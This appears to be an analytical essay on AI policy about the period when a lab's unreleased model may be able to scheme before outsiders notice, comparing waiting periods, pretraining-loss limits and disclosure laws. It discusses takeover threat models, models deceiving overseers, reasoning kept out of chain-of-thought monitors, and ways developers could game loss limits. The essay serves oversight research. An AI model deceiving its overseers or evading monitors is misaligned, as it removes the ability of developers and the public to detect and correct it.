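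The essay starts with how an AI takeover might happen. A company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it has the ability and the desire. The successor's aims depend on the model that built it, so a safety test just before release comes too late if that model was misaligned or loyal to a few people. The delay before release also leaves society less able to understand what is coming, puts the best AI in fewer hands and keeps it from outside safety researchers.

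The first step assumes that AI does enough of the research to shape its successor's aims. This was not yet true at Anthropic in August, when Claude led about a quarter of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. The argument is therefore stronger for future models than for Mythos. The essay's case for releasing Mythos sooner depends more on its claim that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

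Delaying a release widens the gap between inside and outside if work inside continues. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra over cyber concerns. Staff still benefited from having the model early. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding product, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before general release. In a post quoted in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), he adds that the gain in productivity had moved some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's description of product plans, made two days after the launch, so it's weak evidence about the size of the advantage, but it does show that a model withheld from the public can still speed up the company's work.

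It is less clear whether this concentrates power to a dangerous degree. Several companies have models of similar strength, and the top model on public rankings changes every few weeks. A two-month head start matters little if rivals have their own unreleased models. Stix and colleagues argue that the advantage could compound once AI automates research, because the company furthest ahead would improve fastest. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical executive who uses a secret model to gain political power. If every company delayed its releases, a few thousand employees would have better AI than everyone else, even without a single winner.

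People who favour delay want time for testing and safeguards. The trouble with GPT-5.5 supports their case, since a few more weeks might have let the institute finish its checks. Delay also reduces misuse while it lasts. Delaney and Acharya propose treating the period before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the new model to fix software before attackers can use it to break in. Glasswing followed much the same plan.

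The buffer works only while attackers can't get similar abilities elsewhere. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese AI systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If a rival releases an equally capable model after one month, a four-month delay gives defenders one month.

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says it may not over the next one to five years, because gradual releases teach society about the risks and let more people work on defences. A company that holds back for a long time and then releases a much stronger model might catch everyone unprepared. The essay adds that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that having a model refuse to help with them hampers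 defenders less.

Delaying a model's release does not make it safer for the company using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Patel goes further, arguing that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to build its successor, because the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research. This is true of a model that may be deceiving its overseers, but not of misuse. A perfectly honest and obedient model could be safe for vetted researchers to use but dangerous in a terrorist's hands, because the danger comes from the user. Patel replies that monitors too weak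 to catch a bioweapon request can't be trusted to catch rogue agents. But these are different tasks, and a company can watch its own staff's sessions more closely than its customers'.

The employees who spoke to Mills disagree about how to respond to their fears. Some want the companies to keep the strongest models internal and give the public narrower products in fields such as science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models. Under the first policy, V would be zero for every later window, and outsiders would learn that a window had closed only through disclosures or leaks. Stopping training would leave the existing models as they are and give outsiders time to catch up.

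Permanent secrecy might keep a dangerous model away from the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that secrecy would probably fail, because such a model could appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it or escape, and because competition would push companies to release something so useful. These predictions concern systems much more capable than today's, and they apply less strongly to a model that has only just passed the scheming threshold.

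Early release has a cost for the window as well. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs, and the essay considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. If it makes the whole industry move faster, W shrinks. Suppose a company releases at once instead of waiting L months, and as a result the pace rises by a fraction x throughout the window. Ignoring testing time, outsiders then have W/(1 + x) months instead of W − L, and they come out ahead as long as

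x < L / (W − L)

With L = 2 months, a 9% speedup cancels the benefit of immediate release if the window would have lasted 24 months. If the window would have lasted six months, it takes a 50% speedup. If it would have lasted two months or less, outsiders gain from immediate release whatever the speedup, because otherwise they would see none of the window. The case for immediate release is therefore strongest for people who think the window is short.

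A company can also shrink L without releasing the model sooner if it delays its own researchers' use of the model. The AI Futures Project favours this kind of delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomes a mandatory wait before a new model can help develop the next one. Outsiders could test the model during the wait only if they had access to it, which is why Patel wants the company to release it first.

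## Waiting periods, training limits and disclosure rules compared with the window

In his September essay, Amodei explains why he now thinks slowing down is worthwhile. In 2023, models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

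The measures companies have adopted or proposed would add days or weeks. Disclosure rules add no time, but they could let outsiders learn more about the window while it is still open.

### Fourteen days, six weeks and ninety days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlines a federal law on frontier AI. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. Under his proposal, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

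Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

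The table shows how much progress Anthropic normally makes in each period. The lower figures are based on the pace of its released models, and the higher figures on the pace of its unreleased models.

| Period | AECI points | Model steps of 5 points | Anthropic release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 weeks | 2.9 to 4.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 days | 4.1 to 6.9 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.4 |
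| 90 days | 6.2 to 10.4 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 2.1 |

If all progress stopped for 14 days, Anthropic would take 14 days longer to cross the gap between the two thresholds. In 14 days it normally covers between a third and a half of a 3-point gap, but only about a tenth of a 12-point gap. In 90 days it would normally cross all of the 3-point gap and at least half of the 12-point gap.

### What a wait stops

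During a waiting period, however, researchers keep working with the previous model and training runs continue. The researchers lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them.

With a permanent wait of d days, research on any given day goes at the speed it would otherwise have reached d days earlier. If AI did not speed up research, the wait would have no effect. If research speed doubles every T months, the wait multiplies research speed by 2^(−d/T), with T converted to days. The next table applies this to a window that would last six months without a wait.

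| Wait | Added if research speed doubles every year | Added if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 18 days | 47 days |
| 90 days | 28 days | 73 days |

METR found roughly a doubling every year at Anthropic. At that pace, the 14-day wait adds about four days to the window and the longest proposed wait adds about four weeks. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because slower research also delays the models that would have sped it up further, or lower, because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. The 14-day rule adds nothing if Anthropic's staff would have spent two weeks testing a new model before relying on it anyway.

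The more AI speeds up research, the more effect a waiting period has, so it is a reasonable tool against runaway self-improvement even though it has little effect today. Amodei describes the 14-day period as an experiment and says it may get longer.

The wait is probably more useful as time for testing. The restriction covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety staff can presumably use the new model from the first day. But two weeks is short for a thorough evaluation. If testing takes a month, a 60-day wait leaves another month to act on the results before researchers start using the model to build its successor.

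Whether a model triggered a waiting period would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". If it meant a gain of 10 AECI points over the previous model, none of Anthropic's unreleased models would have triggered a wait, because the largest gain from one to the next was 6 points. If the comparison were with Fable 5, the September model would have triggered one, because it scored 11.9 points higher. A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor would give developers an incentive to make smaller improvements from one model to the next.

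The six-week delay to pretraining works differently because it can push back the next base model by the full six weeks. It would lengthen the window by the same amount if the first model capable of scheming needs a better base, which is plausible if the missing ability is unwritten reasoning. It would add less if reinforcement learning on an existing base is enough. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their algorithms until January, so the delayed model may be better than the one they would have trained in November.

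Constantin reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of the most senior leads on capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens moved in earlier months. The effect on the window could be as large as that of the 14-day rule. Suppose Anthropic is crossing a 12-point gap at 3.5 points a month. If the move cut that rate to 3.3 and better oversight raised the scheming threshold by 0.2 points a month, the window would grow from 3.4 months to 3.9. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either effect.

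### A longer window that outsiders see less of

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. But the pause increases the internal lead.

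At the end of November, Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 AECI points ahead of its best public one. If internal models kept improving by 3.5 points a month and the company released nothing until the end of January, the lead would reach about 14 points. The delay to pretraining may slow that improvement.

The pretraining delay lengthens the window by at most about six weeks. If the release pause delays the first useful model, or an equivalent, by more than six weeks, outsiders get less of the window than they would have with neither policy. Anthropic's own safety researchers still gain the full six weeks.

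### When only one company slows down

These steps bind only Anthropic, which is their most obvious weakness. A six-week delay postpones the industry's first model past the scheming threshold by six weeks if the nearest rival is three months behind, but by only two weeks if the rival is two weeks behind, because the rival then gets there first. In general, the gain is the shorter of the delay and the company's lead over its nearest rival. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but such small leads also limit what one company's delay can achieve. Constantin notes that a day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini.

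Anthropic accepts the general point. According to Scientific American, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading labs all took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". The delay to pretraining is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic loses time in a close race. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival pulled ahead.

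Amodei's September plan starts with Anthropic giving outside evaluators access, which it can do alone, then moves on to agreements among companies in democratic countries and finally among governments. He warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. A federal law would solve that problem and bind every company at once.

Congress is not close to passing such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Even Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, did not include them. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's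 federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be written as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers it a bad sign that the company circulated a weaker bill as late as September.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has made progress on safety. Pachocki of OpenAI proposes a limit that ends when researchers reach a goal. Developers would agree on a level of capability, measured by pretraining loss and other metrics, and commit not to pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a goal is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In terms of the window, developers would stay below the scheming threshold until better oversight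 had raised it.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki also expects the usual methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. He doesn't name a number for the first limit, but this range is a natural candidate. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At its average rate since GPT-4o, it would take about seven to eleven months. If agreeing on a limit takes longer than this, the models it was meant to stop could already exist.

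Kaplan of Anthropic agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool, but he objects to basing a limit on it. His simplest objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this objection shows only that a loss limit is incomplete. They would still prefer such a limit to none, because companies could add restrictions on later training once a common standard existed. But they find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

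Pachocki lists the problem himself, along with three others. Losses are hard to compare across companies, a loss figure does not translate into concrete tests of what a model can do, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The missing link to concrete abilities matters most for the window. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. For the same reason, nobody can say whether 0.70 is above or below the scheming threshold.

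### Making the number look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate them. In his examples, reported by 机器之心, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of its training data drift away from that of the test data. Each change could raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

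Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a developer trains a highly capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text fragment containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, and they could find subtler ones by reading the pretraining code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would find it harder to judge a company whose loss got worse because it switched training objectives for legitimate reasons.

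Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks developers could easily raise loss while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company sabotages its result on a given dataset.

Comparing companies raises a separate problem that is easier to solve. Loss is usually averaged per token, the unit of text a model reads, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one company's system splits the words into 130 tokens and the other's splits them into 200, their losses per token are 1.15 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a limit on loss per token would make its models seem closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that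 adjusting for this is not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference, as long as both models take the same test.

### Whether a limit would make training more dangerous

The deepest disagreement is over what developers would do instead of pretraining. Kaplan expects them to do much more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models, and perhaps to slip ordinary text prediction into the later stage of training. Lorica notes that Kaplan also worries labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

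Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier route because of the damage flawed rewards can do. His main evidence is the audits in which Anthropic's stronger base models behaved better, but those audits cover only four models.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan admits that the opposite worry has some support, acknowledging OpenAI's finding that models can do more without a chain of thought as loss falls. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. Kaplan replies that better pretraining improves monitoring models too. That helps when a monitor has actions or text to examine, but even an excellent monitor can learn little about reasoning that the model never writes down.

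The two sides are partly worried about different things. The main concern with better pretraining is that it could make a model able to scheme, while badly designed reinforcement learning could make it inclined to. The window depends only on the ability, so a limit on loss could lengthen it even if Kaplan is right. But the limit might also leave developers with models that were more likely to scheme once they could.

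Evidence on reinforcement learning is still limited. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Such measurements could show whether heavier training on a weaker base model produces worse aims.

Under Kaplan's alternative, developers would keep loss as an early warning and also track a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up research, and how far people remain involved. Of these, the evasion tests come closest to measuring the scheming threshold. The proposal has no single limit that developers agree not to exceed, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when a company had broken its commitment.

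### Progress saved up during a limit

Larsen and colleagues see another drawback, which they call overhang. If a limit stops large pretraining runs but researchers continue to invent better algorithms, the unused improvements accumulate. AI development could then advance very quickly if a company broke the agreement or stole the algorithms, or when the limit ended.

A large jump in capability after a training limit ends could be worse for the window than steady progress. With Anthropic's usual steps of about 5 points, the chance that a model lands in a 3-point gap is 60%. Suppose a limit lasts three months while researchers save up 3.5 points of progress a month. If the first model after the limit uses all of that progress, the step is 10.5 points and the chance falls to 29%. Developers could avoid this by raising the limit in small stages and testing a model at each stage.

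Waiting periods also create some overhang, because researchers get the full benefit of a finished model as soon as the wait ends. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, since the extra time can outweigh the drawbacks of the later burst, but they would much prefer one that also restrained research on algorithms. They add that the agreement needs a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki does not name one. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies devote to AI research. This would restrict the research directly, although a company could move the compute back when the cap ended.

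### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

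The public can read the framework, but the law keeps the summaries out of public records. A company has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. The public therefore learns little about the internal lead from SB 53.

State officials get earlier notice. Suppose a company starts using a model at a random point in the three-month reporting cycle and releases it two months later. There is a one-third chance that no summary is due before release. Counting those cases as zero notice, officials hear about the model roughly three weeks before release on average. If the internal lead is three and a half months, the average rises to two months. These figures assume that the summary mentions the model, which it may not, because the law calls for information on catastrophic risk and a company could provide that without giving capability scores.

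SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such a report would be valuable evidence that a model was close to the scheming threshold, but a developer would have nothing to report if the scheming went undetected. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, so officials could also learn of problems from them.

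New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows a similar approach. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, so the state would learn of a known incident sooner, but not of one the company missed.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Officials could therefore learn of a model before anyone starts to use it. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 to generate data, among other things. If some of that data went into training a commercial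 model, lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of American and European rules, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identify this kind of ambiguity as one of three gaps. The second is that companies assess compliance at particular moments while their internal systems keep changing. Anthropic had three notable internal models between August and November, so a quarterly assessment could be out of date within weeks. The third is that regulators depend on companies to tell them which systems they are running internally.

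### Models below the compute trigger

Both state laws rely on the 10^26 threshold, and Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less compute than that. A company with one model above the threshold still counts as a large developer, but California's requirement for internal risk summaries covers only the models above it. A more efficient model could do more of the company's research and still fall outside that requirement. If all of a company's models stayed below the threshold, these duties would not apply to it, and officials could see none of the internal lead instead of weeks of it.

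机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. That would temporarily cover many more models. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a given level of capability needs only a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. If they become three times as efficient each year, the same reduction takes about two years. Legislators could instead base the trigger on a capability index or on how much a company spends on AI research.

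Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Moving the duty from release to first internal use would give outsiders more visibility than a small change to the compute threshold. If a company published its assessment within a month of first use, outsiders would learn about the model at least one month before release if the internal lead is two months, and at least two and a half months before release if the lead is three and a half months.

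### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. They could therefore follow a model through training and verify that the company was observing a waiting period, which nobody without that access could do.

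| Measure | Visible part of a 2-month lead | Visible part of a 3.5-month lead | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report at release | None | None | The public |
| SB 53 quarterly summary | 0.7 months on average | 2 months on average | California officials |
| Published assessment one month after first internal use | 1 month | 2.5 months | The public |
| Embedded evaluators | 2 months | 3.5 months | The evaluators |

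These figures are upper limits. They assume that companies report on time, that the rules cover the model, and that evaluators get access on the first day of internal use.

Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI, like those already under way at Anthropic. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages such steps across the industry.

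Evaluators can't always publish what they see. Even with Anthropic's redactions, METR's assessment included scores for models that outsiders could not use, which is more than SB 53 requires. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but strongly suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. If he was right, Anthropic considered the figures too sensitive for METR's public report and then released them itself within weeks.

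Companies and evaluators could agree in advance on a few facts that the company may not remove from a report, such as the date of first internal use, a capability score and the results of tests for evading monitors. These would let outsiders date both ends of the window without learning how the model was made. Reports also need to be finished quickly. If a report took twelve weeks, as METR's did, and the model had a two-month internal lead, the report would come out about a month after the model.
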